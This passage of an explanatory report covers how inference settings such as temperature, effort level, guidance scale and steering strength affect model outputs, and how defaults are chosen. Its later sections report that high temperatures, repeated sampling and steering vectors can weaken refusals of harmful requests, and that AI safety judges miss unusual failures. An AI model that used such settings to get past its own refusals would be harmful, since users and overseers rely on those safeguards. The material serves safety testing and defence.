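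In blind comparisons, XTC won 62.3 per cent of preferences for creativity against ordinary sampling at T = 1. Weidmann and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check, such as length limits. XTC lowered the score by no more than 1.7 percentage points at settings that kept most of its gain in diversity, whereas a temperature that produced the same variety of word pairs lowered it by 8.8 points. Much of the trade-off between variety and instruction-following may therefore come from adding randomness in the wrong places.

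### Repetition at low temperatures

At very low temperatures, a model can repeat the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied this in open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, a school maths contest. It counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of its responses, compared with 37 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

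Imperfect learning seems to be a major cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its greedy responses, compared with 4 per cent for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step in a proof 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the smaller model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, it learns to give each of the five a 14 per cent probability. Restating the fact, at 30 per cent, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

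A higher temperature breaks the loop by sometimes selecting another step, but that step is still usually wrong. The smaller models therefore wrote much longer responses than their teacher even when they had stopped looping. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap". *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar limit in models compressed to about two bits per weight. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent and reduced looping. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 16 to 17 per cent, and almost all its responses looped or ran out of space at both temperatures.

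### Google's advice for Gemini 3

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns, without giving measurements, that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning. It also advises developers moving from Gemini 2.5 to delete low temperature settings from their code.

Independent tests have found little change in Gemini 3's accuracy. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) asked Gemini 3 Pro to combine and rotate imagined shapes and found no significant difference between 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 models on physics at 0.7, repeated the work at 1.0 after seeing Google's advice. The gap between the Flash and Pro models narrowed, but the same questions remained difficult. (The second Pro test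 used a newer version of the model, so temperature was not the only change.)

But average accuracy can miss the failures that Google describes. In *StepBench* (2026), a test of practical procedures, most of Gemini 3 Flash's main scores differed by at most 1.5 points between T = 0 and T = 1. On the step-ordering task, however, the model produced 440 answers that the software couldn't read at T = 0, compared with 57 at T = 1.

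Developers report problems both at a temperature of 1.0 and at lower settings. In *Gemini 3.0 flash latency spikes*, a post on Google's forum, one developer described a document task that usually took six or seven seconds at 0.7 but occasionally took about six minutes. Ten trials at 1.0 produced no delays. That fits Google's warning but is weak evidence, because if one request in 20 had a delay, ten trials would show no delays 60 per cent of the time. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, another developer complained that at 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes to code, including removing logic, and said that 0.3 worked far better.

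I think these accounts are compatible. A low temperature could reduce stray edits if the model's most likely output leaves the other code alone, and still occasionally cause the model to loop on a hard problem. The coding complaint is one person's impression, but it concerns something few benchmarks measure. A developer comparing 0.3 with 1.0 should count unrequested edits, delays and unreadable replies as well as correct answers.

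### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which in theory always gives the same reply. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One customer's logits can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

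This usually doesn't change the output. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply continues from a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations across several types of hardware and found them negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

*GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different completions. After the team switched to routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical. Providers can therefore prevent this variation, but developers using a hosted model can't do so on their own. Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at T = 0.

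Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this variation. A service's background temperature is the temperature at which an otherwise repeatable system would vary as much as the service does at T = 0. To estimate it, they ran a small model, SmolLM3-3B, in a stable setup at many temperatures and generated 32 answers to each of 200 questions. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano the same questions 100 times each at T = 0 and looked for the temperature at which the small model's answers were about equally consistent.

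The closest match was 0.05, and using Llama 3.2 3B as the reference model gave 0.10, for an average estimate of 0.075. The estimates for other models, based on only 30 questions each, were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough, since changing the reference model doubled one of them. They also describe each model as served by a particular company, not the model alone.

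The tests cut every answer off after 32 tokens, so they probably understate how often full replies differ. Claude's estimate of zero means its short answers always matched, which does not contradict Anthropic's warning about outputs in general. A school that needs a record of what the maths tutor told a pupil should save the reply, because running the same prompt again may produce a different one, even at T = 0.

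## How default values are chosen

Some defaults come from tests that compare many values. Others depend on how a company trained its model or what the model costs to run, and some spread because developers copy them from other tools. Users see only the number, so they cannot tell whether it came from thousands of test outputs or from someone's example code.

### Sweeps

A sweep runs a model at a series of values and scores the outputs at each one. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used sweeps in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* to choose steering strengths for three open-weight models. For emotions such as anger and surprise, they tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where 1 adds a vector as long as the activation. At each strength, the steered model wrote 55 short pieces on everyday subjects like grocery shopping. Another language model rated the pieces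 from 0 to 100 for emotion, fluency and keeping to the task. The team discarded every strength that scored below 85 on fluency or on keeping to the task, then chose the remaining strength with the highest emotion score.

The result depends on who scores the replies. On a separate benchmark of steered topics, Xenos and colleagues compared a model's ratings of 296 replies with ratings from 23 people. The people and the model ranked five steering methods in the same order, but they agreed only weakly on the fluency of individual replies (a rank correlation of 0.19). People gave 77 per cent of the replies the top mark for fluency, while the model gave 59 per cent of them the middle mark. The same minimum score can therefore be stricter when a model does the scoring than when people do.

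A sweep can also miss a problem that its tests don't cover. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in April 2026, the company added a default limit on message length to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limit four days after adding it.

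### Choosing between adherence and quality

Even with better measurement, someone still has to choose which value to use. Suppose the maths tutor's developer tests five settings and scores each out of 100 for adherence (asking guiding questions) and quality (here, the accuracy of the maths).

| Setting | Adherence | Quality | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| 2 | 65 | 93 | 158 |
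| 3 | 78 | 88 | 166 |
| 4 | 86 | 74 | 160 |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | 140 |

Quality falls as adherence rises across the five settings, so all five lie on the frontier as far as this test can show. With the same measurements, the default depends on the developer's rule for choosing among them. Picking the highest sum of adherence and quality gives setting 3. Maximising adherence while requiring a quality of at least 90 gives setting 2, and lowering that minimum to 70 gives setting 4.

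Each rule sets how much quality counts relative to adherence. Adding the scores treats one point of adherence as worth one point of quality. Setting 4 has 8 more points of adherence than setting 3 and 14 fewer of quality, so it is better only if a point of adherence is worth at least 1.75 points of quality. Setting 2 beats setting 3 only if a point of quality is worth at least 2.6 points of adherence. A school worried about wrong answers might well value quality that highly, but a company whose pupils already have a reliable textbook might not.

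A floor is a more extreme way to weigh quality against adherence. No gain in adherence can make up for quality that falls below the floor, and extra quality above it is given no value. A floor makes sense when there is a real threshold, such as an error rate that the school has promised not to exceed. Without one, the developer is choosing the default indirectly by choosing the floor.

#### The same choice in steering research

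Xenos and colleagues made a judgement of this kind when they chose a floor of 85. "Nothing makes 85 special", they write, and they repeated the selection with other floors. The table shows how much the judged emotion increased compared with the unsteered model, averaged over three models. Contrastive Covariance Steering, the paper's own method, removes from the steering vector anything the target emotion shares with other emotions.

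| Steering method | Floor of 75 | Floor of 85 | Floor of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | +340% | +321% | +276% |
| PCA (main directions of variation) | +292% | +249% | +201% |
| CAA (difference of averages) | +274% | +236% | +180% |
| Linear-AcT (moves activations towards the target's range) | +161% | +161% | +158% |
| SEA (filters activations) | +6% | +6% | +6% |

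Tightening the floor from 75 to 90 cut the effect of CAA by 94 percentage points and that of PCA by 91, because their strongest settings no longer qualified. SEA lost nothing because it hardly changed the text at any strength. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the gap between CAA and Linear-AcT shrank from 113 points to 22. Someone who saw only the results at 75 would think CAA far more effective than Linear-AcT, but given only the results at 90 they might choose whichever was easier to run.

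The choice of floor also changed which method did best on personality traits. The paper's method led at a floor of 85, with an increase of 29 per cent against 24 for Linear-AcT, but at 90 Linear-AcT led, with 25 per cent against 17. This is partly because Linear-AcT's average on one model left out one of the five traits, for which no strength met the floor of 90. A strict floor can therefore make a method look better by removing its worst cases from the average.

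### Matching the conditions of training

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, software marks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The training team chooses a temperature for sampling those answers. GRPO, a common method, scores each answer by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the temperature is so low that all eight answers are the same, they all get the average mark and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the temperature is too high, almost none of the answers are right.

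Training tunes a model on outputs sampled at one temperature or a narrow range of temperatures. Running the finished model at a much higher temperature produces more tokens that training did little to suppress because they rarely appeared in it. Providers therefore have a technical reason to set the default near the training temperature. This may be why Google advises leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0.

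The constraint on training is well supported. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems at many temperatures and got satisfactory results only below 1.4. They also warn that a temperature that looks best early in training can later cause performance to collapse.

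Zhuang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that people must run a model at its training temperature. In another experiment, models trained at 1.0 and 1.2 averaged 23.1 and 24.6 per cent across four maths tests, up from 16.2 per cent before training. They measured average accuracy on two of those tests at a temperature of 0.2. This means much of what the models learned carried over to a far lower setting, although they didn't compare matched and unmatched temperatures directly. A sweep is still needed, and the training temperature is a sensible place to start it.

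### Cost and speed

Claude Code has a runtime setting called effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the default was high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also made usage limits last longer. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

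Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They told Anthropic that they would rather have the higher setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The tests had already shown some loss of quality, but not how much loss users would accept in return for shorter waits. The tutor example raises the same kind of question about how much quality to give up for adherence.

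### How 7.5 became the usual guidance scale

The default guidance scale in Stable Diffusion tools seems to have spread mainly by copying. The example commands for the Stable Diffusion team's previous image generator used a scale of 5.0. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues gave only a rule of thumb in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, that higher scales produce better samples with less diversity. When Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, the instructions in Esser (2022), *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, gave a default of 7.5 without explaining it.

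Rombach (2022), in *stable diffusion*, describes tests on 10,000 photo captions at guidance scales of 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The team ran these tests to compare successive versions of the model, and the tests could not have singled out the default of 7.5. According to a note, the team had not optimised the results for FID. The developers may have chosen 7.5 by looking at pictures, which would have been reasonable, but the instructions don't record how they chose it.

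Other software then adopted 7.5. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists it as the default for Diffusers, a widely used programming library, and DiffSynth-Studio's *Stable Diffusion* lists the same default. Stablecog's *Guidance Scale* reports that defaults for models based on Stable Diffusion tend to be 7 to 7.5, and that Stablecog chose 7 for its own service.

One chip maker's software prepares models on the assumption that users will use guidance. According to RBLN's *Stable Diffusion*, the software defaults to a guidance scale of 7.5. Guidance needs two estimates at each step, so the software fixes the model's batch size at twice the number of images. If a user later turns guidance off, the batch no longer has the expected size, which can cause an error. The user can still change the scale to any value above 1.

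People can mistake a common default for a technical requirement. Stable Diffusion uses a guidance scale only when generating images, not during training. McCormick (2023) believed that Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it with a particular guidance scale and tried to find out what it was, but found only the 7.5 default.

Copying a default makes it easier for people to share prompts that work, because tools with the same settings give more similar pictures for the same prompt. However, the wide use of 7.5 is poor evidence that it is a good value, because most developers probably didn't test it independently.

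### One value for every prompt

Any single default is a compromise between prompts that need different values. In the steering experiments on 50 topics, Xenos and colleagues found that their method's best strength on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0 (no steering) for punctuation marks to 0.9 for references to accountability. Even so, 37 of the 50 best values lay between 0.5 and 0.7, so a default of 0.6 would have been close for most topics. The best strengths for plain difference-of-averages vectors were scattered from 0.1 to 1, which makes a single default much harder to choose. Some of the scatter is probably noise, since each topic had only ten test prompts.

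The best guidance scale also varies with the prompt. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Prompt-Aware Classifier Free Guidance for Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion XL, a later model with a default scale of 5.0. The best scale was 3.0 for the prompt "A white car" and 8.0 for a long description of a silver bowl holding several kinds of fruit. Generating every picture at several scales and keeping the best would be slow, so they trained a small network to predict the best scale from the prompt. Some steering methods similarly adjust their strength during a reply.

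To train the predictor, Zhang and Li generated images for many prompts at several scales and scored them with four kinds of automatic measure, including fit to the prompt and a model of human preferences. The network learned to predict those scores from the prompt's meaning, its complexity (such as its length and variety of words) and a proposed scale. When someone enters a new prompt, the software predicts the scores at each candidate scale and picks the scale with the highest value of

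weighted sum of predicted scores − penalty × (scale − anchor)²

The anchor is a typical scale, and the penalty discourages values far from it. Suppose the anchor is 5 and the predicted sum is 0.70 at a scale of 5 and 0.76 at 8. With a penalty of 0.01, the total at 8 is 0.76 − 0.01 × 3² = 0.67, so the software stays at 5. With a penalty of 0.005, the total at 8 is 0.715, so the software chooses 8. A smaller penalty therefore lets the predictor move the scale further from the anchor.

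On 3,000 new image captions, the method improved FID from 31.04 to 30.74 and the prompt-fit score from 0.31 to 0.33. FID without guidance was 62.44, so most of the benefit came from using guidance at all. In a similar test with generated audio, three of four quality scores rose by 0.02 to 0.12 and the fourth fell by 0.03. These gains are small, and Zhang and Li compared the method with the standard default, not with the best fixed scale from a sweep. A better fixed scale might have given some of the same improvement without a predictor.

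Someone also has to decide which measures the predictor uses and how much weight to give each one. When Zhang and Li trained it on only two of the four kinds of measure, FID was 31.81, worse than with the fixed default, and fit to the prompt did not improve. Deciding on measures and weights takes the same judgement as choosing between the five tutor settings, but it is harder for users to see than a number on a slider.

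It is also unclear who should check the predictor. With a fixed scale of 5.0, a developer can test the one value that every user gets. A predictor might improve results on average but set the scale badly for prompts unlike those in its training data, such as prompts in another language. Zhang and Li report that their predictor worked well on long and ambiguous prompts, but they give no separate scores for these. Whoever supplies the predictor is best placed to publish results for different kinds of prompt, and would need to repeat the tests whenever the image model changed. A developer who adopts it could at least record the scale used for each request, to help trace bad pictures to a poorly chosen scale.

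### Why people keep defaults

These decisions matter more because people rarely change the values. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent chose to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82 per cent remained donors. With no default, 79 per cent chose to donate, so the non-donor default seems to have led many people away from the choice they would otherwise have made.

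*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. For a normally distributed outcome, this moves the average person to about the 75th percentile of the group without the default. The effect varied a lot between studies, and there was some evidence that it was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation. Users would naturally take a technical setting's default that way, because the company that chose it presumably knows more about the model than they do.

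Those studies weren't about AI software, and programmers might be more willing than most people to change a setting. The Claude Code case suggests that many still keep the default. After making medium effort the default, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector that made the level easier to change. Most users stayed on medium anyway. Anthropic gives no percentage, and some of these users may have been happy with faster replies. But enough people objected that the company changed the default back, even though they could have changed the setting themselves.

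Some Anthropic customers could change the default effort level, but Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers using the Claude desktop program or Cowork, the company's assistant for office tasks, could not.

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new effort level, "xhigh", between high and max, and made it the default in Claude Code on all plans. Existing users who had never set a level moved to xhigh automatically. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says Anthropic considers xhigh the best setting for most coding tasks. It recommends high for people who want to spend less without a large drop in quality, and medium or low when cost or speed matters more.

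Someone who had never touched the setting and moved to the new model therefore went from high to medium, back to high and then to xhigh within about six weeks. Each change affected how long they waited and how quickly they used up their allowance. The automatic move applied to everyone who had not set a level, including people who had looked at the options and decided the existing default suited them. They could have kept it only by explicitly selecting the value they already had.

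## Testing a range of settings

A safety or capability test measures a model at particular settings, and the same model may do better or worse at others. So when Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort level, it also changed which test results applied to most users.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows this by switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, without changing the weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the final answer provided real help.

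| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model could be due to chance, but the other three are too large for that. A safety score for the 1.7B model is hard to interpret unless you know which mode the testers used.

### How stable refusals are

Safety tests often put each harmful request to a model only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) put 876 harmful requests to each of four open-weight models 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. Another language model sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got more than one kind of reply.

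Much of this variation occurred without any change in temperature. The next table shows the share of requests that got different kinds of reply across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
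| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Full answers to harmful requests were rarest at T = 1.0, at 3.0 per cent, but Larsen suggests that some replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help anyone. The average alone would make 1.0 look like the safest temperature.

The rules are unclear for most of the unstable requests. Only 11 per cent of the 112 requests related to copyright got the same kind of reply in at least 16 of 20 attempts, compared with all 15 requests about self-harm. A company whose users often ask for song lyrics therefore needs more repeated trials than these averages suggest.

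For Llama, a single reply at T = 0 matched the majority of the five replies 98.7 per cent of the time. At T = 1.0, a single reply matched 90.3 per cent of the time and the majority of three replies matched 94.8 per cent. These figures are slightly inflated because the replies being checked were among the five used to determine the majority.

Few products run at temperatures above 1.0, but newer truncation methods have made higher settings usable for creative writing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At 2.0, the models still refused 91.9 per cent of the time on average. The lowest figure was 84.0 per cent, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three test sets.

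The risk looks larger when people can ask for another reply. At T = 2.0, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the prompts a model had refused got at least one coherent non-refusal in the ten samples. This figure is more relevant than the single-reply average for a product with a "regenerate" button.

Howard and colleagues also offer a remedy. Their software first generates the opening of a reply greedily. If the opening matches a known refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I", the software finishes the reply greedily and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature.

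This raised the average at T = 2.0 from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent, and the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 per cent. It added 2 to 4 per cent to the typical waiting time for ordinary replies, and at least 98 per cent of the prompts a model would have answered still got high-temperature sampling. A developer could therefore allow higher temperatures without losing many refusals. But the method can't add a refusal the model wouldn't make under greedy decoding, and it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

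### Reducing the safety cost of steering

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether steering necessarily has this effect. They steered three open-weight models on self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), then measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests in seven test conditions.

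Their method treats the steering vector as having a part that weakens refusals and a part that produces the trait. An optimiser looks for a direction r, of length 1, whose removal restores refusals. It has to keep the model's output on prompts about the trait close to what the original vector produced, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless requests. The corrected vector is

v − (r · v) r

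For example, if v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). The table gives the average rate of unsafe replies at a steering coefficient of 1. The fourth column gives results for a simpler correction, which removes a refusal direction known from earlier research.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
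| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned correction removed about 93 per cent of the unsafe replies that steering had added for Llama, and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The corrected vectors kept an average of 88 per cent of the intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the models' false refusal rate was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than without steering.

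Li and Kasneci fitted the correction at coefficients of 0.5 or less, in both directions. When they tested it at coefficients up to 1.5, no condition was more than 5 points less safe than the unsteered model. A developer who finds that a vector weakens refusals may therefore be able to repair the vector and keep the trait, but has to test the repaired vector at the coefficient the product will use.

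### How settings move capability scores

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' scores on maths tests depend on how the tests are run. It covered nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On tests with only 30 or 40 problems, changing the random seed alone moved scores by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 per cent, and changing either top-p or the hardware moved it by up to 8 per cent.

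Most of the temperature studies described earlier found much smaller effects on accuracy for temperatures between 0 and 1. The difference probably comes from the choice of models and tests. Pipis and colleagues found that small reasoning models are especially likely to loop at low temperatures. On a 30-problem test, a single problem is also worth 3.3 percentage points.

Differences this large can look like progress. Hochlehnert and colleagues examined published scores that used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged between 1 and 64 attempts. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent from extra training. When Hochlehnert's team ran each model ten times under the same conditions, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 per cent for the model they were trained from. None of these gains was statistically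 significant.

The original model's scores on that test had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If two equally good models vary this much, single runs of each can differ by 13 points. With ten runs of each, the averages should usually be within about 4 points of each other. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

They also recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model before comparing models. This makes sense for research on which training method works best, but a developer who has already chosen a temperature needs the score at that temperature, which may be lower.

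### How many trials a range needs

If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials when none fail, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and getting it back under 1 per cent takes about 475 trials in total, with no second failure.

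This evidence covers only the setting used in the trials. Testing five temperatures takes 1,500 trials. If a developer can change four settings with five levels each, there are 5^4 = 625 combinations, and testing them all takes 187,500 trials, more than ten times the number of replies Larsen generated per model.

Even 187,500 trials can miss unreliable combinations. If 100 of the 625 combinations each fail 1 per cent of the time, about five of them will still pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one wrong pass below 5 per cent, each combination needs about 940 trials without a failure, or about 587,000 trials in all.

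The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Asking the maths tutor one question 300 times shows only how it handles that question. At T = 0 the repeats add almost nothing, because the software makes no random draws. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes three runs at T = 0 with different seeds and notes that the seeds served only as labels.

### Cheaper test plans

A developer can test far fewer combinations by making assumptions about how the settings behave. The figures in the table are based on four settings with five levels each and 300 trials per combination.

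| Combinations tested | Number | Trials | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 625 | 187,500 | Nothing about how settings behave |
| Enough to include every pair of values | 25 | 7,500 | No failure needs three particular values at once |
| The default, then one setting changed at a time | 17 | 5,100 | Settings don't affect one another |
| Only the lowest and highest values | 16 | 4,800 | The worst results are at the edges |
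| Only the riskiest corner | 1 | 300 | Each setting gets riskier in one known direction |

In the plan with 25 combinations, two settings are chosen freely and the others are calculated from them. If the levels are numbered 0 to 4 and the first two settings are at levels a and b, the third is at a + b and the fourth is at a + 2b, with 5 subtracted from each sum until it is 4 or less. Every level of each setting then appears exactly once with every level of each other setting.

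#### When risk rises in one direction

When an effect is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses, testing only the most extreme permitted setting can be enough. For example, if unsafe replies only become more common as the temperature rises, a model that passes at the highest permitted temperature should also pass at lower ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that unsafe replies generally increased with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, with a sharp increase above 0.8 on one benchmark, which suggests testing it first when time is short.

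The assumption that negative coefficients are harmless can fail even for safety. Steering the Qwen models in the negative direction mostly made them safer, but steering Llama in either direction made it less safe. Testing Llama only at positive coefficients would have missed the harm from negative ones.

Different requirements can also fail at opposite ends of a setting's range. High temperatures weaken refusals, for example, while low ones make some models repeat themselves. No single combination of extreme settings is then the worst for every requirement, so the developer has to test at least both ends of the range.

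#### When the worst result is in the middle

Testing a setting at both ends of its range can still miss a problem in between. Latif and colleagues tested a version of OLMo 3, an open-weight model, at six temperatures on two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Two AI judges scored the replies to each set, and the table shows the percentage that each judge counted as unsafe or as fulfilling the request.

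| T | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | SORRY-Bench, its own judge | AILuminate, Claude Haiku 4.5 | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

According to Claude Haiku, the worst temperature was 1.3. Testing only at 0 and 1.6 would have missed it. The differences between temperatures up to 1.0 are probably noise, because a second run of the same model at T = 0 scored 3.0 per cent on SORRY-Bench instead of 3.9. A developer using this model could reasonably allow temperatures up to 1.0, but would need more tests between 1.0 and 1.3 before going higher.

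#### When settings interact

Testing one setting at a time fails when that setting's effect depends on another. When Howard and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2.0 with its default top-p of 0.9, their software classed 99.97 per cent of replies as degenerate, meaning garbled or repetitive. The model stayed coherent at the same temperature with a truncation method other than top-p. Tests should therefore vary temperature and truncation settings together.

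Varying fewer settings can reduce the number of trials more than a clever test plan can. If the developer fixes two of the four settings, 25 combinations remain, and all of them can be tested in 7,500 trials without assumptions about how settings interact.

### AI judges as a weak point

At a minute per reply, a person would need more than 3,000 hours to mark 187,500 replies, so most testers use another language model as the judge. This works well enough in some cases. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing everyday tasks, reports that two students checked every automated verdict and corrected fewer than 5 per cent. But the students were asked to confirm or correct each verdict, which may have made them more inclined to agree. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also considers AI judges good enough for basic assessments of quality and security.

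Judges do worse on subtler problems. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a comparison with human exam markers in which only the largest models came reasonably close, and even they tended to mark leniently. A judge assessing the maths tutor might spot an insult but miss a hint that leads the pupil towards a wrong method.

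The most worrying evidence on unusual replies comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people labelled 6,642 replies that one AI judge had marked as harmful and agreed with it on only 22 per cent. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. The selection left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had correctly marked as safe, so the results don't mean that judges usually do no better than chance. They do show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual ones, which are more common at extreme settings.

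When OLMo 3's temperature rose from 1.3 to 1.6, its unsafe replies fell according to Claude Haiku but rose according to Llama Guard 2. SORRY-Bench's own judge found no unsafe replies at 1.6, which Latif and colleagues attribute to degenerate text. A tester using only that judge might have concluded that the highest temperature was the safest.

Errors by the judge matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the tutor gives a seriously wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 3 per cent of good replies. The judge will then report a failure rate of 3.9 per cent, and about three-quarters of the replies it flags will be fine. If the developer knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

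(3.9 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3) ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent

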